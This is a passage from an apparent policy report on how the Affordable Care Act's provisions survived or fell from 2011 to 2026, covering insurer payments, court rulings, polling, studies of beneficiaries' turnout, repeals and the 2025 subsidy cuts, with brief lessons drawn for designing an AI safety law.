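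People without subsidies fared much worse. The number who bought their own insurance, inside or outside the marketplaces, fell from 6.3 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2018, according to the federal agency that runs HealthCare.gov. Most of this drop came before the short-term plan rule took effect in October 2018 and before the mandate penalty ended in 2019, so rising premiums are the likelier cause. Some of these people found other insurance, but the share of Americans with none rose from 8.6 percent in 2016 to 9.2 percent in 2019. The ACA had promised a working market to everyone who bought their own insurance, but by 2018 it worked well mainly for people with subsidies.

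The price increases did not set off a death spiral because about 85 percent of marketplace buyers had subsidies. These covered most of the increase, so subsidized customers had little reason to leave.

### The payments that Congress blocked

Insurers had no such protection when Congress withheld another payment. The ACA set up "risk corridors" to share unexpected gains and losses between insurers and the government during the marketplaces' first three years, 2014 to 2016. An insurer owed the government money if a plan's costs came in more than three percent below a target, and the government owed the insurer if they came in more than three percent above it. This was meant to encourage insurers to enter a market where nobody knew how sick the customers would be.

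Many insurers set their first prices too low. Gluck's *Holding Congress to its Word* attributes this partly to the Obama administration's late decision to let people keep older plans that did not meet the ACA's standards, which kept many of those people out of the new market. For 2014, profitable plans owed $362 million, while the government owed unprofitable plans $2.87 billion.

Senator Marco Rubio called the payments a taxpayer-funded bailout and pushed for a rider, a clause attached to a spending bill, to stop them. Congress passed one in December 2014 and renewed it for the next two years. It barred the health department from using its main sources of money for these payments, which left only the money that profitable insurers paid in. Insurers received 12.6 percent of what they expected. By the end of the programme, the shortfall was more than $12 billion.

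Gluck, a Yale law professor who sees the rider as political sabotage, cites one count of 18 marketplace insurers that closed. Experts also partly blame the rider for the failure of 16 of the 23 non-profit insurers the ACA had created. Nearly a million people lost their coverage as a result, some mid-year. Economists have estimated that the missing payments could account for at most 86 percent of premium growth from 2015 to 2017. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because insurers had underpriced their plans and the programme was due to end after 2016.

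Insurers sued for the money and won 8–1 in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that the words "shall pay" had created a debt, whether or not Congress had set money aside for it. Other parts of the ACA made payments depend on available funds, but this provision did not. The riders had blocked particular sources of money without cancelling the debt, and the Court would not assume that Congress had repealed the obligation by failing to fund it. Insurers could therefore collect from a standing fund that pays court judgments against the government. Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he doubted that insurers had a right to sue.

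The ruling came too late for the insurers that had closed. Those that survived had waited for years, and more than 64 suits were still pending that May, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Joint Status Report* (2020). One was from Independent Health, a New York insurer owed $15.9 million for 2015 and 2016, which could not claim interest for the delay. AHIP (2019), the insurers' association, had warned the Court that a loss for the insurers would make the government a less reliable business partner. Even after the win, an insurer deciding whether to join a new federal programme would have reason to consider how long payment took.

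The decision also helped insurers that had sued over the cost-sharing payments. In August 2020 an appeals court ruled that the government owed them money, but the extra tax credits they had received through silver loading would reduce the amount. In June 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear an insurer's claim for the full sum (SCOTUSblog, *Maine Community Health Options v. United States*).

### Protection by formula and protection by allies

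The same law created the tax credits, the cost-sharing payments and the risk corridors, and each followed a formula with no fixed ceiling. But only the tax credits had a permanent appropriation, and only they were paid without interruption. A formula determines how much the government owes, but without an appropriation, opponents can withhold the money and force the recipients to sue for it.

Political allies did not save the other two payments. Democrats controlled the Senate when Congress passed the first risk-corridor rider, and Obama signed the spending bill that contained it. Blocking the rider would have risked a wider budget fight for the sake of insurance companies. In 2017 hospitals, insurers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all asked Congress to fund the cost-sharing payments, and it did not. Both payments were also easy to attack as bailouts because they went to insurers. The tax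 credits usually go straight to insurers too, but each one lowers a particular person's premium, so voters would notice losing them.

State regulators still had to approve higher silver premiums for the formula to work, and many of those who did so worked in Republican states. They didn't need to support the ACA, because loading brought federal money to their residents and helped keep insurers in the state, while refusing it would have hurt their own voters. Such incentives are more dependable than loyalty to a law because they work even where the governor wants the law repealed.

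Allies in Congress later helped protect the law. The administration considered restricting silver loading by regulation, but in December 2019, when Democrats controlled the House, Congress barred such restrictions for 2021. The automatic increase in subsidies might have been easier to stop if Republicans had still held both chambers.

Much of the law had no automatic funding and was exposed to cuts. The administration could cut funding for advertising and navigators by more than 80 percent because officials set those budgets each year. Staff who test AI systems or investigate incidents under an AI safety law would normally also depend on yearly budgets, unless the law gave them a permanent source of money, such as a fee on developers. A permanent appropriation protects a programme from officials and from Congress's failure to act, but Congress can still rewrite the formula or set an expiry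 date, as it did with the enhanced credits that ended in 2025.

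## Whether people who gained from the law defended it

Congress's willingness to rewrite the formula behind the tax credits depends partly on how voters would react. Many of the ACA's supporters expected people who gained insurance to defend the law. Researchers have tested this with polls, repeated interviews with the same people, comparisons between states and a lottery. Support for the law rose once Republicans could repeal it, but there is much less evidence that its beneficiaries turned out to vote in its defense.

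### Sixteen years of polling

KFF has asked the public about the law since 2010, using a question that calls it both the Affordable Care Act and Obamacare. The table shows the share of each group with a favourable opinion. The figures up to 2025 come from the KFF series that Dionne and Keeney review. The 2026 figures come from KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024), which KFF has since updated, and KFF's *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026). The Republican figure for January 2026 comes from *A Focus on Affordability*, a summary of the same poll by HAP, a hospital association.

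| Date | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 42% | 69% | 34% | 11% |
| October 2017 | 51% | 77% | 53% | 22% |
| September 2025 | 64% | 94% | 64% | 36% |
| January 2026 | 58% | 91% | 62% | 22% |
| March 2026 | 61% | 90% | 64% | 32% |

In October 2016, almost three years after the main benefits began, only 45 percent of adults viewed the law favourably. A year later, after the repeal attempt, 51 percent did. KFF's *Tracking the Public's Views on the ACA* (2026) describes this as the most notable shift in its polling series, and favourable views have outnumbered unfavourable ones ever since. Support rose again after the pandemic and the larger subsidies of 2021, reaching 62 percent in March 2023.

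Part of the long-run increase in favourable views comes from a change in method. KFF relied on random telephone calls until July 2022 and now interviews most people online, where very few skip the question. About one person in ten had no opinion in October 2016, but only one in a hundred gave no answer in September 2025 (KFF 2025). Among people with an opinion, the favourable share rose from 50 percent to about 65 percent. Most of the increase therefore seems to be real, since this rise of 15 points compares with 19 among all respondents.

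The law became more popular in every group, but opinion of it did not become less partisan. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 58 points in October 2010 and again in September 2025 and March 2026.

The timing suggests that the repeal attempt raised the law's popularity more than the first three years of benefits had. National polls can't prove this, since Democrats may have rallied to the law just because Trump was attacking it.

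### Why a threat might do more than a benefit

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often care more about losing something than about gaining something of equal value, a tendency called loss aversion. Someone might have been pleased to get Medicaid in 2014 without changing any political opinion, and then have reacted strongly in 2017 to the prospect of losing it.

A threat to take benefits away also makes people notice them. Patashnik and Zelizer had worried that people would not recognise the ACA's benefits as government help, but a vote in Congress to abolish those benefits makes the government's role hard to overlook.

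When the Reagan administration proposed cuts to Social Security in the early 1980s, political participation among the elderly jumped. But the parties were less polarised then, and a Republican pensioner could oppose the cuts without feeling disloyal. In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022) asked whether a threat would still mobilise a law's beneficiaries when party loyalty was much stronger. They expected party loyalty to outweigh people's experience of a law while the law was safe. Once its opponents could really repeal it, they expected that experience to count for more, even among Republicans.

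### The same people from 2010 to 2018

To test this, Mettler and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults in the autumn of 2010 and interviewed them again every two years until 2018. They included extra people with low incomes. Of the original group, 691 took part in the last round. Each time, people rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavourable) to 9 (strongly favourable), with 5 as neutral. They also reported how much the law had affected their family's access to care and how important health care would be to their vote.

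The researchers then modelled each person's rating, taking into account the rating that person had given in the previous round. They tested whether party, income and perceived benefit had a different effect in 2018, the only round after Republicans had tried to repeal the law. Support rose most in three groups:

- **Republicans.** The predicted rating for a strong Republican went from about 3 in the earlier rounds to about 4 in 2018. Strong Democrats were at about 6 and moved less.
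- **People with low incomes.** Among people with incomes under $35,000, the increase was about 0.65 points larger than among everyone else, whose ratings rose only slightly.
- **People who said the law had not affected their access to care.** By 2018 they supported it about as much as people who said it had affected them a great deal.

In 2018, strong Democrats in the panel also said health care mattered more to their choice of candidate than it had before, while strong Republicans said it mattered less.

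A strong Republican who scored 4 on this scale still disliked the law. The threat seems to have softened Republican opposition more than it turned Republicans into defenders of the law. Softer opposition can still help a party-line law, because politicians gain less from promising repeal when their own voters have stopped caring about it.

The result for people with low incomes fits loss aversion well, since they had the most to lose. Loss aversion is a weaker explanation for people who saw no personal benefit from the law, because by their own account they had nothing to lose. Mettler and colleagues suggest that these people came to value the law because it helped relatives or neighbours, or because they might need it later. They might also have disliked the repeal bills for reasons largely unrelated to their own insurance.

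The study's main weakness is that it measures the threat only by the year. Everyone in the panel lived through 2018, so there is no unthreatened group for comparison, and anything else that changed between 2016 and 2018 could have produced the same pattern. The researchers found no similar shift in opinions on immigration and Social Security spending, which makes a general change in political mood less likely. But that check does not rule out an effect from the individual mandate. Congress voted in December 2017 to end the mandate's penalty, and some Republicans may have disliked the law less once its most unpopular part was due to end.

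### Opinion in states with and without the Medicaid expansion

The Supreme Court's 2012 ruling let states refuse to expand Medicaid, which gave researchers the comparison group that the panel lacked. They could measure how opinion changed in states that expanded Medicaid against how it changed in states that refused. Events that affected the whole country, such as Trump's election, should largely cancel out.

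Sances and Clinton, in *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, used nearly 300,000 survey responses to estimate how the Medicaid expansion changed opinion of the ACA. The expansion made people 1.5 percentage points more positive about the law and 2.2 points less likely to support repeal. These are averages over everyone surveyed, most of whom did not gain Medicaid, so the effect on those who did could be considerably larger.

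The timing of the effect supports the argument that a threat to the law activates support for it. Campbell (2020), in *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks*, a review of this research, reports that Sances and Clinton found higher approval in expansion states after the 2016 election had made repeal credible. The difference was largest among adults under 65 with less education, who were more likely to qualify for Medicaid. This is better evidence for the argument than the panel, because people in expansion and non-expansion states lived through the same national events. It isn't conclusive, since the expansion states were already more Democratic, so their residents may have reacted more strongly to Trump.

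Other studies in the review also found that personal experience affected people's views of the law. Katherine McCabe found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about the law if they had gained insurance through a marketplace than if they had it through an employer. William Hobbs and Daniel Hopkins found that marketplace buyers viewed the law more favourably than people who stayed uninsured. They found the same for people in their early sixties, whose premiums the law had limited.

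Hobbs and Hopkins also found that marketplace buyers became less favourable toward the law when premiums jumped where they lived. The marketplaces therefore created critics as well as supporters, and a policy that makes private insurance more expensive can turn some buyers against the law.

### Whether new beneficiaries voted

People can like a law without acting to protect it. Most studies of political action have measured registration and turnout, because good records exist for both.

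*The Politics of Policy* (Clinton and Sances 2018) compared counties within 100 miles of a border between a state that had expanded Medicaid and one that had not. For example, a poor adult in Kentucky could get Medicaid in 2014, while a similar adult across the border in Tennessee could not. If the expansion itself changed behaviour, the change should have been largest in counties where many people had incomes low enough to qualify. In those counties, the expansion cut the share of people without insurance by about ten percentage points.

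Registration in the same counties rose about 3 points between 2010 and 2014 compared with similar counties across the border, and about 4 points between 2012 and 2016. It did not change in counties where few people qualified. As a check, the researchers pretended 1,000 times that a random set of states had expanded Medicaid. The effect on registration was as large as the real one in only 3.2 percent of these trials for 2014 and 1.4 percent for 2016.

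The effect on voting was weaker. After adjusting for differences between counties, Clinton and Sances estimated that turnout in 2014 rose by 2.4 percentage points where many people qualified. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 5.1, so the true effect could have been zero. By 2016 the estimate was almost zero, even though Trump was campaigning on repeal.

Some people may have registered to vote simply because a form came with their Medicaid application, since a 1993 statute requires public assistance offices to offer voter registration. The registration effect therefore may not reflect any wish to defend the law. County totals also don't show who registered or which party they supported.

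A lottery provides a cleaner test, though it predates the ACA. In 2008 Oregon had room for 10,000 more adults in one of its Medicaid programmes and a waiting list of about 90,000, so it drew names at random. Winners and losers were alike on average, so any later difference between them should come from winning. *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (Baicker and Finkelstein, 2019) matched the names to the state's voting records.

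Winning only gave people the right to apply, and many winners did not get coverage. Because winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by about 25 percentage points, the researchers estimated the effect of Medicaid itself by dividing the difference in turnout between winners and losers by that figure. The difference was roughly 0.6 points, which implies that Medicaid raised turnout by 2.5 points among those who got covered, compared with turnout of 34 percent among the losers. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated effect was larger among men (5.4 points) and in counties that voted for Obama (3.6 points).

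Baicker and Finkelstein found no effect in any later election up to November 2010, when the experiment effectively ended because the state had let the losers enter a new lottery. They also warned that the increase in 2008 may not have come from insurance. Winning something from the government could itself encourage people to vote, and applicants may have been offered a registration form. The experiment came before the ACA, so it can't show how people react when one party threatens to take their insurance away.

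Other studies have mixed results. Campbell reports that Jake Haselswerdt compared turnout in House races in 2012 and 2014 and found that it fell less in states that had expanded Medicaid. Turnout normally falls between a presidential election and a midterm. But some of the extra voters seem to have been opponents of the law. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues found that the Medicaid expansion lowered turnout in congressional elections and raised it in presidential ones, while the growth of private insurance had the opposite effects. A study of young adults who could stay on a parent's plan found little effect of any kind.

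Campbell calls the findings on political participation "modest and mixed", which seems fair. In the two best-designed studies, Medicaid may have slightly raised turnout among people who had recently gained it, but the effect was gone two years later.

### Why the response was small

Many people do not know what the law does for them. In June 2010 about seven in ten adults knew that it stops insurers from refusing people because of their medical history. By February 2024 only 39 percent did, according to KFF, although two-thirds said it was very important to keep that rule. People got used to the protection and forgot where it came from. They would find it even harder to see what an AI safety law does for them, because its main benefit would be accidents that never happened.

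The law's beneficiaries also lack a sense of being one group, as Oberlander and Weaver had noted. Campbell contrasts them with the elderly, who are numerous, easy to recognise and sometimes live together, and points out that few organisations bring ACA beneficiaries together. Many beneficiaries are also young or poor, and young and poor people vote less often.

The law's benefits can disappoint the people who receive them. Campbell argues that people want to be sure they can afford care, but that the law often gave them insurance with high premiums or deductibles. In a March 2022 KFF poll, about a quarter of adults said the law had helped their family and one in five said it had hurt them. Most of those who felt hurt blamed higher costs. The law may not have caused all of those increases, but people who believe it did are unlikely to defend it.

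Party loyalty even affects whether people accept the law's benefits. Campbell cites an experiment in which Republicans who needed insurance were less likely to sign up when sent to HealthCare.gov than when sent to a private website selling the same kind of coverage. Dionne and Keeney report that 45 percent of people who buy their own insurance are Republicans, and most of them buy it through a marketplace. Millions of Republicans therefore use the law's marketplaces, but using them doesn't necessarily lead people to support the law.

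Some of these obstacles may fade with time. Campbell notes that Social Security took decades to turn the elderly into a political force, as benefits grew and politicians began to court older voters. Most studies of the ACA cover only its first few years. Campbell also thinks that voting may be the wrong thing to measure, because many people vote out of habit or duty. Protests and calls to Congress are more closely tied to a particular law. Both were common in 2017, but there are no good data on how many participants had gained insurance from the ACA.

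### When people actually lose the benefit

Losing a benefit can reduce people's political participation, even though the threat of losing it can increase participation. In the mid-2000s Tennessee removed about 170,000 people from its Medicaid programme. A study by Haselswerdt and Jamila Michener, described by the health policy news outlet Tradeoffs (2023), found that turnout fell most in the counties where the most people lost coverage. Losing insurance can leave people with debts and untreated illness, which may make politics seem less important. If this holds elsewhere, beneficiaries can best defend a law before its opponents succeed, and cuts that take effect quickly may weaken the people who would campaign to reverse them.

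The expiry of the 2021 enhanced credits at the end of 2025 also tested how people react to a threat, and the result fits the theory less well. In September 2025, 78 percent of adults, including 59 percent of Republicans, wanted Congress to extend the credits, according to SSRS, the firm that conducts KFF's polls. But only 39 percent had heard or read even "some" about the coming expiry.

The issue then dominated the news during the long government shutdown that autumn, and by early November Republican support for an extension had fallen to half. SSRS (2025) described partisan loyalties as deepening. The share of Republicans who viewed the ACA itself favourably dropped from 36 percent in September to 22 percent in January. With a margin of error of about six points for each party, that drop is too large to be noise, though about two-thirds of it had reversed by March.

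Republicans had warmed to the law by 2018, when it was under threat, but they turned against it in late 2025. One difference is that in 2017 Republican leaders were visibly trying to take insurance away from people, whereas in 2025 they could say that a temporary increase in subsidies was ending on schedule and blame the ACA for high premiums. The threat of losing benefits probably builds less support for a law when its opponents can believably blame the law itself for the loss.

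Even people who had marketplace plans disagreed about who was to blame for rising costs. In a KFF survey of this group, reported by ClearHealthCosts (2026), 54 percent of registered voters put "a lot" of the blame on Republicans in Congress, and 34 percent put it on congressional Democrats. Among Republicans, whose own bills had gone up, 60 percent blamed the Democrats, as their party did.

### Medicaid on the ballot

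Referendums let people vote on a policy without voting for the party behind it. Between 2017 and 2022, voters in seven states approved the Medicaid expansion after Republican governors or legislators had blocked it. Maine was the first, in November 2017, with 59 percent in favour. In 2018 the expansion won 61 percent in Idaho, 54 percent in Nebraska and 53 percent in Utah. In 2020 it won 53 percent in Missouri and just over 50 percent in Oklahoma, and in 2022 it won 56 percent in South Dakota. Trump had carried all of these states except Maine in 2016.

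Many Republican voters must have supported the expansion for these measures to pass. Most people who voted yes would not get Medicaid themselves, so the results are better evidence that the policy was popular than that its beneficiaries defended it. They probably also overstate its popularity, because campaigners chose states where they thought they could win and the federal government would pay most of the cost. In Montana, which had already expanded Medicaid, voters in 2018 rejected a plan to continue the programme with money from a higher tobacco tax, but the legislature renewed the expansion anyway.

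Some state legislatures resisted Medicaid expansion even after voters approved it by referendum. Utah's at first replaced the voters' version with a narrower one, and Missouri's refused to fund the expansion until the state's highest court ruled against the legislature. Voters in these states mostly kept electing Republicans, much as Galvin and Thurston would have predicted.

The referendums also suggest that senators' votes did not closely follow opinion in their states. The six Republican senators from Idaho, Nebraska and Utah all voted in July 2017 to end the expansion nationwide without a replacement. Sixteen months later, majorities in all three states voted to join it.

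### Whether any of this moved votes in Congress

The measured effects are too small to explain by themselves why repeal failed in 2017. A policy that makes people 2.2 points less likely to support repeal would deter few senators from voting for it, given that most Republican senators voted for deeply unpopular bills. The turnout effect had also disappeared by the 2016 election, which chose the Congress that tried to repeal the ACA.

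Very small effects can matter in a close race. Maggie Hassan won New Hampshire's 2016 Senate race by about a thousand votes, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the state's adults. The state had expanded Medicaid in 2014. Clinton and Sances can't rule out that expansion raised or lowered turnout in the 2016 presidential election by about one point in counties where many people qualified. The expansion could have decided the Senate race without showing up in their results, but many other things could have decided it too.

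The larger changes in opinion came too late to explain the 2017 votes. Mettler and colleagues interviewed people in the autumn of 2018, more than a year after those votes. Their findings are more relevant to the midterm elections that November, when Democrats won the House and ended any chance of a party-line repeal until Republicans regained unified control in 2025. Health care motivated Democrats more that year and Republicans less, which would have helped Democratic candidates. But people's accounts of what drives their vote are unreliable, and a president's party usually loses House seats at midterms.

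Beneficiaries may have had more influence through what politicians expected them to do than through what they did. A senator who fears a backlash may vote against repeal before any backlash occurs, and studies of turnout would not detect this. The six Republicans who voted for repeal in 2015 and against nearly the same bill in 2017 fit this explanation. Support for the law also grew once repeal became possible, which suggests that fear of a backlash was reasonable. But nobody has measured how much of the senators' caution came from fear of voters and how much from their own concern about what the bill would do.

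The dispute over the enhanced credits gives some idea of how much such fear can achieve. In December 2025 four House Republicans, three from Pennsylvania and one from New York, joined Democrats to force a vote on a three-year extension against the Speaker's wishes. Four were enough because the House was closely divided. Dionne and Keeney recount that one of them, Brian Fitzpatrick, told reporters, "We report to our constituents." But the Senate had already blocked an extension, and the credits expired at the end of the month. Because the credits had an end date, their defenders needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to keep them, whereas in 2017 the ACA's defenders had needed only enough votes in one chamber to stop a bill.

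## What opponents did remove, from 2011 to 2026

Congress has also removed parts of the original 2010 law, which did not include the enhanced credits. Until 2019 it did so mostly with votes from both parties, but in 2025 Republicans made much deeper cuts on their own.

### Repeals up to 2019

The table shows the main repeals and the final votes on the bills that contained them.

| Provision | Repealed | House vote | Senate vote | Who wanted it gone |
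|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1099 reporting rule | April 2011 | 314–112 | 87–12 | Small businesses |
| CLASS long-term care programme | January 2013 | 257–167 | 89–8 | Republicans, and Democrats worried about its cost |
| Individual mandate penalty | December 2017 | 224–201 | 51–48 | Republicans |
| Medicare cost-control board | February 2018 | 240–186 | 71–28 | Doctors, hospitals, Republicans and many Democrats |
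| Taxes on costly plans, insurers and medical devices | December 2019 | 297–120 | 71–23 | Employers, unions, insurers and device makers |

Only the mandate penalty ended without any Democratic votes. Most of the repeals were in bills mainly about something else, so a vote for the bill was not necessarily a vote against the ACA provision. The 2019 repeals, for example, were part of a spending bill that kept the government open. But many Democrats also supported repeals that came up separately. The House voted 307–111 to abolish the Medicare board in November 2017, and 419–6 to abolish the tax on costly plans in July 2019.

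The Form 1099 rule would have made businesses report to the tax authorities every supplier they paid more than $600 a year. The CLASS programme was insurance that would have paid cash to people who became disabled. It was voluntary and had to accept sick applicants, so it risked the same death spiral as the state insurance markets of the 1990s. In October 2011 the Obama administration concluded that it could not make the programme pay for itself. Congress repealed the programme before anyone had enrolled.

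The Independent Payment Advisory Board was to propose Medicare savings whenever spending grew faster than a target, and its proposals would take effect unless Congress acted. Neither Obama nor Trump appointed any members. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Actions to Modify the Affordable Care Act in the 111th-115th Congresses* (2018) lists six laws that took back the board's funding before Congress abolished it.

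Both unions and employers opposed the Cadillac tax on costly employer health plans. Unions objected that it taxed benefits their members had won from employers, according to International Business Times' *Healthcare In The US*. More than 1,000 employers signed a letter against it, and the Senate repeal bill had over 60 cosponsors, according to *Cadillac, Other ACA Taxes Repealed in Spending Bill* by Mercer, a benefits consultancy that campaigned against the tax. Congress postponed the tax from 2018 to 2020 and then to 2022, and repealed it before anyone had paid it. Congress also suspended the taxes on insurers and medical devices for some years before repealing them.

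The three taxes would have raised about $373 billion over ten years. *Congress Quietly Repeals More of Obamacare*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that Congress kept the benefits and dropped the taxes meant to pay for them, which made the law more popular than it would have been if taxpayers had met the full cost. This is a fair criticism of the law's promise not to add to the deficit. It also qualifies the polling, because people were judging a law whose costs Congress had partly moved to future taxpayers. But Mercer is wrong that little of the law's major funding remained apart from the employer penalties, since the taxes on high earners and the savings in Medicare stayed.

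ACA supporters also gained from the 2019 deal, which, according to Money and Markets, stopped the administration from ending either automatic re-enrolment or silver loading.

### Which provisions fell and which stayed

These repeals suggest that Congress removes provisions that impose costs on organised groups and keeps those with identifiable beneficiaries. The three taxes, the Medicare board and the Form 1099 rule all fit this pattern, as does Congress's treatment of hospitals. The ACA was supposed to reduce extra Medicaid payments to hospitals with many poor patients, because more of those patients would have insurance. By mid-2018, six laws had postponed or otherwise changed these reductions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Meanwhile, Congress kept the tax credits, the Medicaid expansion and the right of young adults to stay on a parent's plan.

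There are some clear exceptions. Large employers are well organised but still owe a penalty if they do not offer insurance, and high earners still pay the ACA's extra taxes on wages and investments. Congress ended the mandate penalty even though it fell on people with no lobby, and insurers and hospitals wanted to keep it. Republicans disliked the penalty and needed money for their 2017 tax cuts. Ending it saved more than $300 billion over ten years in official estimates, because fewer people would take subsidised insurance.

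Organised groups seem to have succeeded when they had allies in both parties. Unions gave Democrats a reason to oppose the Cadillac tax. Device makers employ many people in Minnesota and Massachusetts, and Democratic senators from both states supported repealing the device tax. High earners and large employers had no comparable Democratic support for ending the provisions that cost them money.

The second half of the pattern fits better if limited to people already receiving a benefit. Disabled workers would have been easily identifiable beneficiaries of CLASS, but it had not yet paid anyone. Congress also repeatedly cut the ACA's Prevention and Public Health Fund, which pays for programmes such as vaccination. The first two cuts alone came to $9.75 billion. The fund helps many people a little, and few of them would notice a cut.

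The survival of the rules on pre-existing conditions is the hardest to explain, because they are regulations that impose costs on a powerful industry and do not pay anyone. Insurers had accepted the rules in return for new customers, and the tax credits continued to bring in customers after the mandate penalty ended. Without the credits, insurers would probably have fought the rules, as their associations had been ready to do in 2012 if the mandate fell.

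Patients also had a clear idea of what they would lose. KFF has estimated that about 54 million adults under 65 have a condition that could have led insurers to deny them coverage before the ACA. In 2018, many Republican candidates promised to protect such people, although House Republicans had voted in 2017 to let states weaken the rules protecting them.

Senate procedure also protected the rules, because a reconciliation bill probably could not have repealed them. It is hard to say how much each of these causes mattered. The procedural protection is the most likely to carry over to an AI safety law. A duty to test or audit AI systems has little effect on the federal budget, so opponents would normally need sixty Senate votes to repeal it. But the law's sponsors would usually need sixty votes to pass it.

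### The cuts of 2025

Republicans regained unified control in January 2025. That July they used reconciliation to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut taxes and reduced spending on health and other programmes. The Senate approved it 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House gave final approval 218–214. No Democrat voted for it.

Three Republican senators opposed the bill: Collins, Paul and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Skinny repeal also lost three Republicans in 2017, and it failed because the party had 52 senators then, rather than the 53 it had in 2025. The bills were very different, and the tax cuts gave senators a strong reason to vote yes in 2025, but the bill could survive three defections only because of the extra seat.

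CBO estimated that the Act would reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years and leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034. The largest coverage losses come from a work requirement. Most adults covered by the Medicaid expansion will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. Parents of young children, people with serious health problems and some others are exempt. States must also check the eligibility of expansion adults every six months instead of every year.

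Supporters of work requirements say that adults who can work should, and that Medicaid should focus on people who cannot. Critics say that many people who work or qualify for an exemption will lose coverage because they fail to complete the paperwork. Arkansas's experience lends the critics some support. The state introduced a work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost Medicaid before a federal judge blocked the requirement in 2019.

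The Act also restricted the marketplaces. It ends tax credits for many immigrants in the country legally. From 2028 it will require buyers to prove they are eligible before receiving a credit, which effectively ends automatic renewal for people with subsidies. Buyers who underestimate their income must now repay the whole excess credit, whereas the law used to cap repayment for those with lower incomes.

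Congress left the Medicaid expansion in place, and the federal government still pays 90 percent of its cost. The 2017 bills would have ended that arrangement. But the Act clearly leaves the law less generous than it was in 2010, when Congress based eligibility for the expansion mainly on income and did not require anyone to work.

In 2025, Republicans did not need a replacement for the ACA, and they delayed most of the losses. States do not have to enforce the work requirement until January 2027, two months after the midterm elections. The ACA's sponsors faced two national elections before its main benefits began, while the sponsors of the 2025 cuts faced one before most people could feel the effects.

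### How the enhanced credits expired

Democrats created the enhanced credits in a pandemic relief law in 2021 and a year later extended them to the end of 2025. No Republican voted for either law. The end date lowered the official cost estimate, which covers ten years. CBO later estimated that making the credits permanent would add $350 billion to deficits over a decade.

Such an end date, called a sunset, gives opponents the advantage that the ACA's defenders had in 2017, because opponents can win by blocking a renewal bill at any one stage. In the Senate, 41 votes are normally enough to block it. Opponents also don't have to vote to take a benefit away.

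Democrats tried to force a renewal of the credits by refusing to support a spending bill without one. The government shut down on October 1, 2025, for 43 days, the longest shutdown up to then. It ended when a small group of Senate Democrats accepted a promise of a vote on the credits. WHYY's *Senate rejects extension of health care subsidies* reports that the parties never held serious negotiations afterwards, and that many Republicans had made clear they wanted the credits to end.

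On December 11, the Senate voted 51 to 48 for a three-year extension, short of the sixty votes it needed. Bloomberg Law's *Enhanced ACA Credits Poised to End After Senate Votes* (2025) lists Collins, Murkowski, Sullivan and Josh Hawley of Missouri as the four Republicans who supported it. A Republican alternative, which failed by the same margin that day, would have put $1,000 to $1,500 a year into health savings accounts for people who chose plans with low premiums and high deductibles, according to States Newsroom's *US Senate hits stalemate on solution to spiraling health insurance costs* (2025).

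John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said the larger credits encouraged premiums to rise and left taxpayers to cover ever larger subsidies. Bill Cassidy, who co-wrote the Republican alternative, described even a one-year extension as a giveaway to insurers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects Obamacare Credit Renewal, Teeing Up Premium Spike*. The credits do shield most buyers from price increases, which gives insurers less reason to keep prices low. But the original ACA credits do the same, so letting the larger ones lapse could not solve that problem.

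On January 8, 2026, after the credits had expired, the House voted 230–196 to extend them for three years. The four House Republicans who had joined Democrats had forced the vote. Seventeen Republicans voted for the extension, many from closely divided districts, according to The Fiscal Times' *House Passes 3-Year Extension of Obamacare Subsidies* (2026). ABC News' *17 House Republicans vote with Democrats to extend Obamacare subsidies* (2026) reported that Thune said there was "no appetite" for it in the Senate. A bipartisan group of senators worked on a two-year version with an income limit, but Congress did not pass that either. Trump had said he would rather not extend the credits.

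Fifty-one Senate votes were enough to defeat skinny repeal in July 2017, but not enough to extend the credits in December 2025, so the credits expired. The December vote may slightly overstate support for the extension, since some senators could have voted yes because they knew it would fail. But the comparison still shows how much protection defenders lose when a benefit has an end date.

The original credits have a permanent appropriation, so they needed no vote in 2025. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that about 87 percent of marketplace customers still received a subsidy in 2026. Many customers therefore kept one part of their subsidy and lost the other, mainly because Congress had written the two parts differently.

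Sunsets are less dangerous when both parties want a programme to continue. The ACA created a community health centre fund that needed periodic renewal. Republican Congresses renewed it in 2015 and 2018, although in late 2017 they let it lapse for nearly three months before providing temporary money. They also renewed funding for an ACA programme that sends nurses and other visitors to families with young children.

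A sunset clause is a serious risk for a party-line law, because the other party could let the rules expire without holding a vote. It can still appeal to the drafters of an AI law, because the technology changes quickly and some legislators will support only temporary rules. A scheduled review would be safer if the rules stayed in force until Congress changed them.

### What happened to enrolment

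The table combines figures from Pogue and Corlette's *Emerging State Data Paint a Bleak Picture of 2026 Marketplace Enrollment* (Commonwealth Fund) and two 2026 KFF publications, *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* and *The Average Marketplace Deductible Grew by About $1,000 Per Person in 2026*.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who signed up | about 24 million | about 23 million |
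| People with paid coverage in February | 21.8 million | 19.2 million |
| Average enrolment over the year | 22.3 million | 17.5 million (projected in May) |
| Average monthly premium after tax credits | $113 | $178 |
| Average annual deductible | $2,759 | $3,786 |
| Share of sign-ups in bronze plans | 30% | 40% |

Sign-ups fell by only about 5 percent, but many people dropped out when the bills arrived. The average premium payment rose by 58 percent even though many buyers had moved to cheaper plans. The average subsidised buyer would have had to pay 114 percent more to keep the same plan, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million After Big Jump* (2026). The switch to cheaper plans also explains much of the rise in deductibles.

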